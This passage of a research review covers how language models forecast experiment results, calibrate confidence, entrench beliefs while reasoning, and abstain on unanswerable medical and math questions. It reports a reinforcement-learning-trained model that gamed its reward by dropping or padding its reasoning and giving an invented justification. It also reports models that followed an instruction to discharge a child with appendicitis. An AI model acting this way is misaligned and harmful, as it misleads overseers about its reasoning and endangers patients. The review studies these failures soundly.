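The system might also have used a superficial cue. New papers usually report that their own method wins, so a model could do well by picking the newer idea. But the system was about as accurate when the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas also made little difference. Wen and colleagues then had a language model propose hundreds of other possible cues, such as more specialised methods, and tested 289 of them. On average, accuracy was 81.3% where the cue pointed to the winner and 68.5% where it did not. The system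 therefore did not depend entirely on any of these cues, but the gap is large enough that some of them may have helped, which Wen and colleagues accept they can't rule out.

The cleanest check for leakage used 35 unpublished ideas, about half from a language model and half from researchers. Experts had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with an existing method and dropped the ties, which left 33 pairs. The system correctly predicted the winner in 21 of them (63.6%). Coin tosses would do at least this well about 8% of the time. Always picking the new idea, or always picking the existing method, would also beat 50% if that side won more often. The result is encouraging but weak evidence that the system can forecast new work.

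### A smaller model and its reasons

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained much smaller models to make similar forecasts. They collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and asked which idea in each pair had scored higher on a particular benchmark. With the same two-order scoring, training raised the accuracy of Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B from 20.1% to 77.1%. GPT-5, without special training, reached 61.1%. The trained model was right on 71% of the pairs with the closest results and about 85% of the rest.

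The main test was easier than real forecasting in one respect, because its training and test sets covered the same years, although Mule and colleagues put no idea in both. On 705 newer pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, the same model scored 45.7%, almost the same as GPT-5. A version trained to reason first scored 49.1%. The best version scored 67.5% on the pairs collected by Wen and colleagues. Some of what the models learned evidently carries over to new material, but they lose much of their advantage there.

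The written reasons were a poor guide to the quality of the forecasts. Mule and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct predictions that came with reasoning. One model stopped giving reasons partway through training, and when the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated the same few sentences. Another justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. These two models scored 72.7% and 71.4%. A third wrote coherent reasons but scored no higher, at 71.4%.

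### Current models and records of experiments

Models from 2026 can make useful forecasts without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose changes to small machine-learning programs and then ran the changes. Five models predicted the new score from the old score, the idea behind the change and the code. Across 269 ideas, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 82% of the time about whether the score would rise or fall, compared with 76% for GPT-6 Astra and 69% for Kimi K3.

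Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.49, so the actual results accounted for about half of the variation in its predictions. Under a simple statistical model, choosing its top-ranked idea would capture √0.49 = 70% of the gain available from the best one. It still made some confident-looking mistakes. In one case, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold stronger penalty on large parameters in an image classifier, expecting the change to do harm. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would drop by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00.

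Bansal and colleagues asked for harmful changes in half the cases, so that the results would vary in both directions. This probably made the task easier than a real project, where every idea is supposed to help. They found no sign that models favoured their own ideas.

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that records of past experiments improved Claude Opus 5's rankings much more than extra reasoning did. They had the model rank changes to the training of a small language model, and scored how well its ranking matched the real one, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. Raising its reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved the score from 0.61 to 0.65. Adding records of earlier experiments at the lowest setting improved it to 0.89. With these records, the weakest of 13 models ranked the changes better than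 the strongest did without them. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, however, more reasoning did help the best models.

Past results can mislead when circumstances differ. Wang and colleagues also tested a simple program that predicts the effect of a change from the most similar changes in the records. One proposed change was a variant of Muon, a training algorithm that had usually helped in other projects, so the program predicted a gain. But this project already used Muon, and the variant made the result worse. Claude had no records but could read the project's setup, and it predicted almost exactly how much worse the result would be.

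### When ideas look better than they are

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether ratings of research ideas still hold after the ideas are carried out. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas written by researchers and by a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the model's. They assigned the ideas at random within each person's preferred topics and did not allow changes to the core method. Each researcher wrote a short paper, and 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10.

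| Rating | Human ideas, before → after | Model's ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

After the experiments, all four ratings fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones. The model's ideas ended with lower scores on average, but none of the differences was statistically significant when each idea was counted once, so the results do not establish that the model's ideas were worse. For effectiveness, the model's ideas began 1.17 points ahead of the human ideas and ended 0.66 points behind, a relative drop of 1.83 points. The firmest conclusion is that the model's ideas lost their early lead.

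Ratings of the proposals were also poor predictors of which ideas would do well. The correlation between overall ratings before and after the experiments was −0.09 for the model's ideas and 0.16 for the human ideas. With only 24 model ideas and 19 human ideas, the study could have missed a modest positive relationship. The reviewers' comments suggest why the ratings matched poorly. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and rated how exciting that would be. Afterwards, they could see the results and also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements.

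The study shows that a proposal can persuade experts without being likely to work, which is a problem for any system that selects ideas by how good they sound. It does not measure how well models rank ideas, because human experts gave the ratings.

### Ranking by tournament

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that selects hypotheses by tournament. In the published tests, it ran on Gemini 2.0. Some agents propose hypotheses and others review them, using web searches. A ranking agent then compares two hypotheses at a time and picks a winner, using a simulated debate for the leading ones. Other agents combine or refine the leaders, and the new versions join the tournament.

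The system keeps score with Elo ratings, which come from chess. The expected result for hypothesis A against hypothesis B, on a scale from 0 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), is

expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

After a match, A's rating changes by a constant K times the difference between the actual result and the expected one. Suppose A has a rating of 1200, the starting value for every new hypothesis, and B has 1400. A's expected result is 0.24. If A wins and K is 32, a common choice in chess, A gains 32 × 0.76 ≈ 24 points and B loses 24.

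In Co-Scientist, a language model compares the hypotheses, so a high Elo rating means that the model tends to prefer the hypothesis. Across 203 research goals, ratings rose the longer the system ran, but Gottweis and colleagues caution that Elo is not an independent measure of truth. They also asked experts to rank the outputs of four AI systems on 11 goals. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, close to the 2.5 that four equally good systems would each average.

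A better check used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Answers with higher ratings were more often right, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. But these questions have known answers, which a model may have learned or be able to work out, so the result does not show that the tournament can predict the result of an experiment nobody has run.

Co-Scientist's laboratory results are more relevant. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, specialists chose five drugs from its 30 top-ranked candidates, and three of them inhibited cancer cells. In a second search, for drugs with no earlier evidence against the disease, one of three worked, KIRA6. It was 18 times as potent against one leukaemia cell line as against a non-leukaemia control, but two other leukaemia lines needed about five and ten times as much of the drug as the control did. Of seven drug combinations,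 five worked better than the same drugs used separately in one cell line, and three did in another. For liver fibrosis, experts picked three top-ranked targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in miniature lab-grown livers.

These results show that the system can propose hypotheses worth testing, but they provide little evidence of how well it ranks them. Experts usually made the final choice, and nobody tested a comparable set of low-ranked candidates. If the low-ranked candidates had succeeded equally often, the tournament would have added nothing. In one case the top-ranked hypothesis proved right, which is impressive but limited evidence. The hypothesis explained how certain mobile pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species, and it matched a discovery that the researchers who set the question had made but not yet published.

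### Deciding what to test first

Even an imperfect ranking can save a lot of work. Suppose a laboratory has 16 ideas. If it tests them in random order, it will reach the best one after 8.5 experiments on average. If a model ranks the best idea above each of the others 77% of the time, an average of 15 × 0.23 = 3.5 ideas will come before it, so the laboratory will reach it on about the fourth or fifth experiment. At 63.6% accuracy, it would take between six and seven. Wang and colleagues measured a similar benefit when they chose three of 16 real candidates. Adding records from the same project cut the gain lost by missing the best candidate by an average of 58%, compared with using Claude's forecasts alone.

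The ranking does not show whether the top idea works, because it may only be the best of several bad ones. *CytoCoScientist* (2026), which describes an AI system for biological research, treats its ratings as priorities for testing. A model compares the hypotheses in pairs, and the top four in each round go forward. The system then tests their predictions against patient data and separately reports any effect in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

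A laboratory that can run a few extra experiments could also test some low-ranked ideas, chosen at random. If the low-ranked ideas succeed as often as the high-ranked ones, the laboratory should stop relying on the ranking.

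## Why does confidence rise without new evidence?

People tend to find a hypothesis more likely after explaining why it might be true, or just imagining that it is. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews the evidence. In one experiment before the 1976 US presidential election, some people imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. People then rated a candidate's chances higher if they had imagined him winning, although nobody had learned anything new about either candidate. Koehler argued that explaining or imagining a hypothesis leads people to treat it as true for a while, which changes how they see the problem, how they interpret evidence and what further evidence they look for. Asking people to explain the opposite outcome can reduce the effect.

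A language model can become more confident that a backup job is slowing down a server just by writing a paragraph on why it might be. The model's belief may change as it writes, but by conservation of expected evidence, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the change from the starting belief. If someone can tell that a model at 50% will reach 60% after three more paragraphs, the model should be at 60% already.

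### Measuring predictable changes

Mathematicians call a quantity that obeys this rule a martingale. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured how far models depart from it (this is not the He who studied sharpening). They had models reason step by step about yes-or-no questions. Because models often report their own confidence badly, a separate judge, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and estimated the probability of "yes" at each step. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the results:

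change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score. If M is zero, the starting belief does not help predict the change. If M is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise compared with beliefs that start low. For example, with M = 0.1 and a constant of −0.05, a belief of 80% rises by 3 points on average and a belief of 20% falls by 3. He and colleagues call this pattern belief entrenchment.

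The study tested six models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and the Scout and Maverick versions of Llama 4) on three kinds of question. Some asked for forecasts of events after the models' training data ended. Others came from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite arguments against their opinions. The rest asked whether a conference had accepted a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model was tested with no system prompt, with one telling it to be critical of its own opinion, and with one telling it to argue only for that opinion.

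This made 54 combinations of model, question type and prompt. M was positive in 51 of them, and significantly so in 48. The three where it was not positive all involved paper reviews and the one-sided prompt. M averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for opinions. These figures are for a single step of reasoning, so the effect may build up over a long answer. Telling the models to be critical made little difference. Including some further tests, M averaged 0.072 with that prompt and 0.075 with none. DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model of the six, was significantly less prone to entrenchment than the others.

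In the further tests, two copies of a model debated, each taking one side. On forecasts, none of the 18 debate scores differed significantly from zero, and 12 were slightly negative. This resembles the human finding that explaining the opposite outcome helps. But debate did not help in every domain, since 11 of the 18 scores on paper reviews were significantly positive.

Random errors by the judge are unlikely to explain the positive scores. If GPT-4o overestimates a starting belief, it underestimates the change that follows, which lowers M. A bigger concern is that GPT-4o was prompted to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so M may partly measure how persuasive it finds the text. Two people who rated small samples broadly agreed with GPT-4o's ratings, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72.

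A positive score also doesn't show that the final belief is too strong. Suppose a model starts with 60% confidence in claims that are true 80% of the time, and reasoning raises its confidence to 80%. The rise is predictable, but it corrects a starting belief that was too weak. Checking whether confidence rose too far requires knowing the true answers.

### What overconfidence costs

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening and a model claims 90%. Half the time the error is 0.1, and half the time it is 0.9, so the expected squared error is

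0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41

If the model says 50%, the error is always 0.5 and its square is 0.25. More generally, if the true chance is p and the model claims q, then

expected squared error = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model cannot reduce the p(1 − p) part without learning more about the event. The (q − p)² part is the error added by stating the wrong confidence. Because the difference is squared, large exaggerations add disproportionately more error than small ones. Claiming 60% for an even chance adds 0.01 to the expected error, while claiming 90% adds 0.16.

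On the forecasting questions, He and colleagues found that models and prompts with Martingale Scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. With step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question, while a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one worse than 0.25.

The paper calls this link causal, which goes too far. Its statistical analysis controls for differences between models, prompts and types of question, but no experiment changed entrenchment while holding everything else fixed. The link also did not appear for paper reviews, which He and colleagues suspect is because acceptance decisions are partly arbitrary.

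### Does longer reasoning make models overconfident?

If each reasoning step entrenches a belief a little, longer reasoning might do more harm. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) tested this in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, using statements from reports by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel. The panel's scientists often end a statement with a label such as "high confidence", based on the evidence and how far experts agree. Lacombe and colleagues hid the label and asked models whether it was low, medium, high or very high.

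One study varied how many tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could use for reasoning. On 300 climate statements, the model chose the right confidence label 41.7% of the time with no reasoning and 45.0% with a budget of about 64 to 192 tokens. Accuracy then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The model also became more overconfident, choosing labels that were too high by 6% on average with no reasoning and by 21% with 384 tokens. On a second set of questions, about the strength of evidence that various substances cause cancer, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% once the model began to reason.

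The climate results in Lacombe and colleagues' paper don't fully support its conclusion that longer reasoning consistently harms calibration. Accuracy was the same at the largest reasoning budget as with no reasoning, and the early improvement amounts to only ten statements. Also, a model that picks "very high" in this test is guessing how sure the scientists were, rather than reporting how sure it is of its own answer.

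Search helped far more than reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right label 48.7% of the time without search and 89.3% with it. Three people without expertise in climate science scored 36.2%, and a small language model trained on thousands of labelled statements scored 53.7%. But the IPCC's reports are online, with the labels printed after the statements, and Lacombe and colleagues don't describe any step to keep the search from finding them, so the models may have looked up the answer instead of weighing the evidence. The result still shows the value of outside evidence, but it doesn't show that search would help as much when nobody has published the answer.

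In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini how confident they were in their answers to questions from five benchmarks. The models' stated confidence was often above 85% even when they were wrong. Mei and colleagues used a common measure called expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

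They then compared low, medium and high reasoning effort in o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. The gains were clearest on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, where accuracy rose by 10.8 points and calibration error fell by 5.5. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose slightly, but calibration error rose more. This makes sense if a model can work out the answer to a science problem by reasoning but cannot recover a fact it never learned. When it lacks the fact, more reasoning produces more text supporting its guess without giving it a better reason to believe the guess.

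Mei and colleagues also found that, on questions the models got wrong at every level of effort, calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Because accuracy on these questions is zero, calibration error equals average confidence, so o3-mini became 7 points more confident in answers that were all wrong. Mei and colleagues cite similar evidence that people become more confident when they have more time to think, even if their answers don't change. However, choosing only wrong answers makes any rise in confidence look harmful. The same rise on right answers would be an improvement, which is how overall calibration could get better while the models became more confident in their wrong answers.

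### The "calibration drift" study

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose that calibration improves with a little reasoning and then gets worse. They explain this with a "hypothesis lock-in" model, in which a language model settles on a hypothesis in its first few tokens and everything it writes afterwards depends on those tokens. The later text therefore tends to support the first hypothesis, right or wrong, and the growing agreement raises the model's confidence.

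Llama 3.1 8B answered 47 trick questions, such as how many days a frog needs to climb a 10-metre wall if it climbs 3 metres each day and slides back 2 each night. (It takes eight, because the frog reaches the top on the eighth day before it can slide back.) Four prompts asked for different amounts of reasoning. The average confidence in the table is the accuracy plus the reported gap between confidence and accuracy.

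| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap (points) | Reported calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 | 10.4 |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 | 5.0 |
| Several approaches, with checking | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 | 1.5 |

The last column cannot be right, because the expected calibration error must be at least as large as the overall gap, and in every row it is much smaller. When a model is overconfident in some groups of answers and underconfident in others, the errors partly cancel out in the overall gap but not in the calibration error.

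Contrary to what the paper's title suggests, overconfidence (the gap between confidence and accuracy) roughly halved between the shortest and longest reasoning. Confidence was above 95% throughout and had little room to rise, so most of the change came from higher accuracy. That rise in accuracy is also hard to explain with the lock-in model, in which a wrong first hypothesis stays wrong.

Hiremath and Hiremath also acknowledge that only 574 of the study's 1,368 responses were usable, mostly because the rest lacked a readable answer or confidence figure. If the model was less likely to give a number when it was unsure, the remaining responses would make it look more confident than it was. The researchers tested a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, but only without reasoning. These figures don't support the lock-in idea, though it may still be correct.

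### Converging on an answer

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) controlled for whether answers were correct and still found that vision-language models, which answer questions about images, were less confident when they reasoned for longer. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier studies. Models tend to write more about harder questions, and may rightly be less confident about them. Lacombe and Mei varied the amount of reasoning on the same questions, so the difficulty stayed the same.

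Welch and colleagues attribute overconfidence to the answer's dependence on the reasoning before it, rather than to length. One way to estimate a model's confidence is to use the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer. Suppose the model has to measure an object in a picture and its reasoning ends with "so it is 3 inches long". The next answer token is now almost certain to be "3", whether or not the object is 3 inches long. The probability shows that the answer agrees with the reasoning, but it is little evidence that the reasoning is right.

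Suppose a model reasons about the picture ten times and reaches 3 inches in six runs and 2 inches in four. In each run, it might give its final answer a probability of 99%. The 60% agreement between runs is a better measure of its uncertainty because it reflects the chance that the reasoning could have gone another way. But agreement doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct, since a model can make the same mistake in every run.

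The table shows how well three measures of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba. A score of 0 means the ranking was no better than random, and 1 means every right answer ranked above every wrong one. MathVista contains mathematical questions about images, and the other task was to name the breed of a cat or dog.

| Measure of confidence | MathVista, without → with reasoning | Pet breeds, without → with reasoning |
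|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer tokens | 0.43 → 0.22 | 0.71 → 0.23 |
| Model's judgement of whether its answer is correct | 0.47 → 0.56 | 0.71 → 0.31 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.35 → 0.68 | 0.53 → 0.26 |

On MathVista, reasoning raised accuracy and made two of the three measures more useful. On pet breeds, where step-by-step reasoning is of little use, accuracy fell slightly and all three measures got worse. Across the datasets, token probabilities rose for both right and wrong answers, but the other two measures did not generally rise.

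Welch and colleagues tested their explanation by hiding every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and remeasuring the answer's probability. They used 3,900 questions about images that also required general knowledge. The score for token probabilities rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 it had without reasoning. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen tokens raised it only to 0.21. The answers were the same in each case, which means much of the drop from 0.50 to 0.14 must have come from the reasoning stating the answer in advance.

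This problem affects programs that read token probabilities more than people who read a model's stated confidence. The evidence on stated confidence is mixed. Yoon and colleagues, cited by Welch and colleagues, found that slow, exploratory reasoning can improve calibration in text models. Mei and colleagues found the same on average, with exceptions for factual questions that reasoning could not settle.

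Doubtful words in the reasoning don't necessarily mean low confidence. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) looked in seven open models for phrases that went with high or low probabilities for the final answer. "Perhaps" and "maybe" went with higher probabilities, as did many phrases containing "wait". "Let's check" and mentions of mistakes went with lower ones.

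Ozaki and colleagues argue that the phrases affect confidence, but their experiments give weak support for this. Telling models to avoid the confidence-raising phrases lowered calibration error in six of the seven models, but telling them to use the phrases also lowered it in five. If the phrases caused overconfidence, the two instructions should have had opposite effects. The results are more consistent with some general effect of adding an instruction. They don't establish that a model that writes "perhaps" is unsure, or that removing the word would make it better calibrated.

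### Confidence in an answer that looks like the model's own

Some overconfidence is present before any long reasoning begins. Developers first train a model to predict text, then to follow instructions and chat. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open models before and after this second stage on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They took the probabilities a model gave the options as its confidence. On average, the second stage raised accuracy by 3.7 points and calibration error by 13.1. Putting the question in a chat format added another 2.7 points to the error.

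They then tested whether models were more confident in answers that seemed to be their own. They showed each model a question and one of its four options as the answer, placed in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's. The model then output its confidence that the answer was correct. The table gives the extra confidence, in percentage points, when the answer appeared in the model's turn.

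| How the model expressed confidence | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token "true" | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| A percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The open models were two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They differed widely, which the paper's top figure of "up to 26%" doesn't show. When the models stated their confidence in words, Qwen3 30B was 46 points more confident in "its own" answers, and Llama 3.1 70B only 2.5 points.

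Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. It is the opposite of what they would expect from sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. They attribute it to the model treating having given an answer as a sign that it must have had good grounds. This would be somewhat reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, but the researchers had put each option, right or wrong, into the model's turn. The bias also appeared on mathematics problems and open-ended questions, with average differences of 7.5 to 19.6 points.

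A developer can use this finding without further training by presenting the model's answer as the user's and then asking the model how confident it is. On MMLU, this reduced calibration error by an average of 10 to 26 points, depending on how the models expressed confidence. The method resembles the experiment by Chen, Su and colleagues in which models flagged more false claims when the claims appeared to come from somewhere other than their own reasoning.

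The speaker's label may not account for the whole effect of the fix, because when the models gave percentages, the wording also changed from "your answer" to "the answer". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also measured confidence in all four options, three of which are always wrong, so anything that lowers confidence across the board will improve calibration. A model that gave every option 25% would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between them. In these tests, confidence in right and wrong options overlapped heavily under both labels, so the fix made the models less overconfident without clearly making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

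Mei and colleagues tried another way to separate an answer from its assessment. They gave a fresh copy of the model the question, reasoning and answer, and asked how confident it was in the answer. When the prompt told the copy to look for flaws, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA. But it got worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave nearly twice as many answers a confidence of 90% to 95%. With a neutral prompt, average calibration error rose slightly. A second look can also make a model more confident in its answer, so a developer would have to test this method on each model.

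### Comparing an answer with its rivals

Only one of the four options in a multiple-choice question can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. In experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the average total was 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. A total above 100% shows that the model is overconfident, even when nobody knows the right answer.

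In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested an early way to make a model consider alternatives. They asked models for the probability that one of their own answers was true. The models' estimates were better when they were first shown several other answers they had produced for the same question. Disagreement among those answers gives a model a reason for doubt that a single answer would not.

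Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, turn the comparison into a calculation called DINCO, short for distractor-normalized coherence. A distractor is a rival claim that the model generates itself. Suppose a model has no information about someone named Kang Ji-hwan. It might assign 60% confidence to his being born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to 1990. Wang and Stengel-Eskin call this suggestibility, meaning that the model assigns a claim more confidence because it appears in the prompt. They note that this can be rational, since a user's question may itself be a clue. But that reason doesn't apply when the model generated the years itself.

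To correct for suggestibility, they assume that it multiplies the model's confidence in every rival claim by the same factor, β. If the rivals cover every possibility, the underlying confidences add up to 1, so the stated ones must add up to β. Dividing by the total therefore removes the exaggeration:

adjusted confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …)

Here c₀ is the stated confidence in the main claim, and c₁, c₂ and so on are the stated confidences in its rivals. For the two birth years, the total is 1.2, so the adjusted confidence in 1980 is 0.6/1.2 = 50%. If the model also gives 30% to a third year, the total is 1.5 and the adjusted confidence falls to 40%.

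To prevent double counting, a separate, smaller model checks whether claims imply or contradict one another. If the list contains the same claim twice in different words, each version counts for half. A rival that doesn't contradict the main claim counts for little or nothing, since both could be true.

DINCO then averages the adjusted confidence with the share of the model's sampled answers that agree with the main claim. If the model names 1980 in three out of ten attempts, the final figure is (40% + 30%)/2 = 35%. The two measures carry different information. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin had Qwen3-8B produce ten answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, the answer it was most likely to generate was also the one it rated most highly for only 592 of them.

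On average across the models tested, DINCO reduced expected calibration error by 7.7 points on trivia questions, 9.2 on SimpleQA and 5.5 on claims in biographies, compared with the best existing method. With 10 calls to the model, it also did better than measuring agreement among 100 answers. This suggests that asking about rivals provides information that repeated sampling doesn't.

DINCO also spread the confidence scores out. Without this correction, Qwen3-8B gave so many trivia answers a confidence of 100% that even the strictest threshold would have accepted about 24% of the wrong answers. DINCO separated right answers from wrong ones even among those that had originally scored 100%, so a user could set a stricter threshold.

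The method works only if the model finds at least one of the rivals believable. Suppose it is 90% confident that the backup job is slowing the server and gives the memory leak and heavy traffic 5% each. The total is already 100%, so the adjusted confidence stays at 90%, even if the backup job isn't the cause. When the total is below 100%, the "max" in the formula leaves the stated confidence unchanged. Without the "max", a model that gave its answer 20% and its only listed rival 10% would end up 67% confident in its answer.

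Missing alternatives cause a different problem when the model's confidences total more than 100%. Suppose the model gives the backup job 70%, the leak 60% and traffic 50%. DINCO's formula scales these down to 39%, 33% and 28%, which add up to 100% and leave no probability for a cause the model never thought of, such as a failing disk. If there is a 40% chance that the true cause is missing from the list, the backup job should get about 23%. We can't estimate that 40% from the model's confidence in the three listed causes.

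## Do models notice when the evidence cannot decide?

Someone asks a model how much prednisone to give a dog and says the vet prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. A 10-kilogram dog would need 50 milligrams and a 30-kilogram dog would need 150. The model can't work out the dose by reasoning alone, so it should ask for the weight.

To recognize when the evidence cannot decide a question, a model has to notice that a fact is missing and work out whether that fact could change the answer. It can fail by guessing the missing fact, or by refusing to answer when that fact would make no difference.

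### Questions that nobody could answer

The dog example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 sets of questions. It includes more than 35,000 questions on which a model should abstain, either by declining to give a definite answer or by pointing out what is wrong with the question. Some lack a key detail, while others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training. To make unanswerable mathematics and science questions, the researchers took ordinary problems and deleted everything before the final question.

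One study tested 20 models from 2024 and 2025 and measured how often each abstained when it should. Rates ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, for example, did about as well as the version with 8 billion.

Training models to reason made them worse at this. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention on unanswerable questions fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had made the models more accurate on answerable questions. The reasoning models often invented the missing context and then solved the resulting problem. Letting s1.1 reason for longer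 raised its accuracy but did not make it abstain more, and on one set of mathematics problems it abstained less. For OpenAI's o1, more reasoning had mixed effects.

The models' reasoning often contained doubts that their final answers left out. These doubts may not mean that the models had spotted the problem and ignored it. When the researchers counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, abstentions also rose on questions that did have answers, especially with s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "wait" and criticise itself.

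### Exam questions with the right answer removed

Doctors use the term "premature closure" for committing to a diagnosis before there is enough information. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five models for it. They took 500 questions based on US medical licensing exams (MedQA) and 490 from African medical schools (AfriMed-QA), and deleted the correct option from half of them. The models could choose one of the remaining options or abstain.

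They also used 861 health questions from the HealthBench benchmark and 191 queries that physicians wrote to push models into unsafe answers. The table shows how often each model committed to an answer when it should have held back, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that urged caution.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
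| MedQA | 55% → 48% | 64% → 42% | 75% → 29% | 78% → 53% | 81% → 65% |
| AfriMed-QA | 53% → 45% | 68% → 47% | 73% → 34% | 74% → 48% | 82% → 66% |
| HealthBench | 34% → 28% | 21% → 16% | 24% → 16% | 45% → 38% | 25% → 19% |
| Adversarial queries | 77% → 62% | 74% → 54% | 90% → 76% | 91% → 82% | 59% → 51% |

The exam questions are a practical case of van Fraassen's bad lot. If a model only ranks the options, it will always find a best one, but working out the diagnosis first will reveal that the correct option is missing. The cautious prompt, which told models to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct, lowered the average answering rate from about 70% to 48% on both exams. Grok 3 improved most but became less accurate on the questions that still had a correct option, where the other four models lost only about one point of accuracy.

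The open-ended results are harder to interpret. On HealthBench, the models did worst when a question lacked details but seemed harmless, committing too early in 73% to 96% of these cases, compared with 5% to 36% when the question lacked details but hinted at an emergency. However, in the harmless cases, any direct answer that didn't seek clarification was counted as committing too early. When one patient described recurrent hand tremors, Grok 3 listed possible causes and gave interim advice before recommending a follow-up visit, which many patients would find useful. GPT-5.4, which had the lowest rate on HealthBench, also supplied the main grades, although a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with it fairly well.

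Some of the adversarial queries do not test whether a model notices missing evidence. One described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and told the model to write notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied under both prompts. This is dangerous, but the models had strong evidence and followed a bad instruction despite it. The 78% average on the adversarial queries therefore overstates how often the models failed to notice a lack of evidence.

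### Waiting for more information

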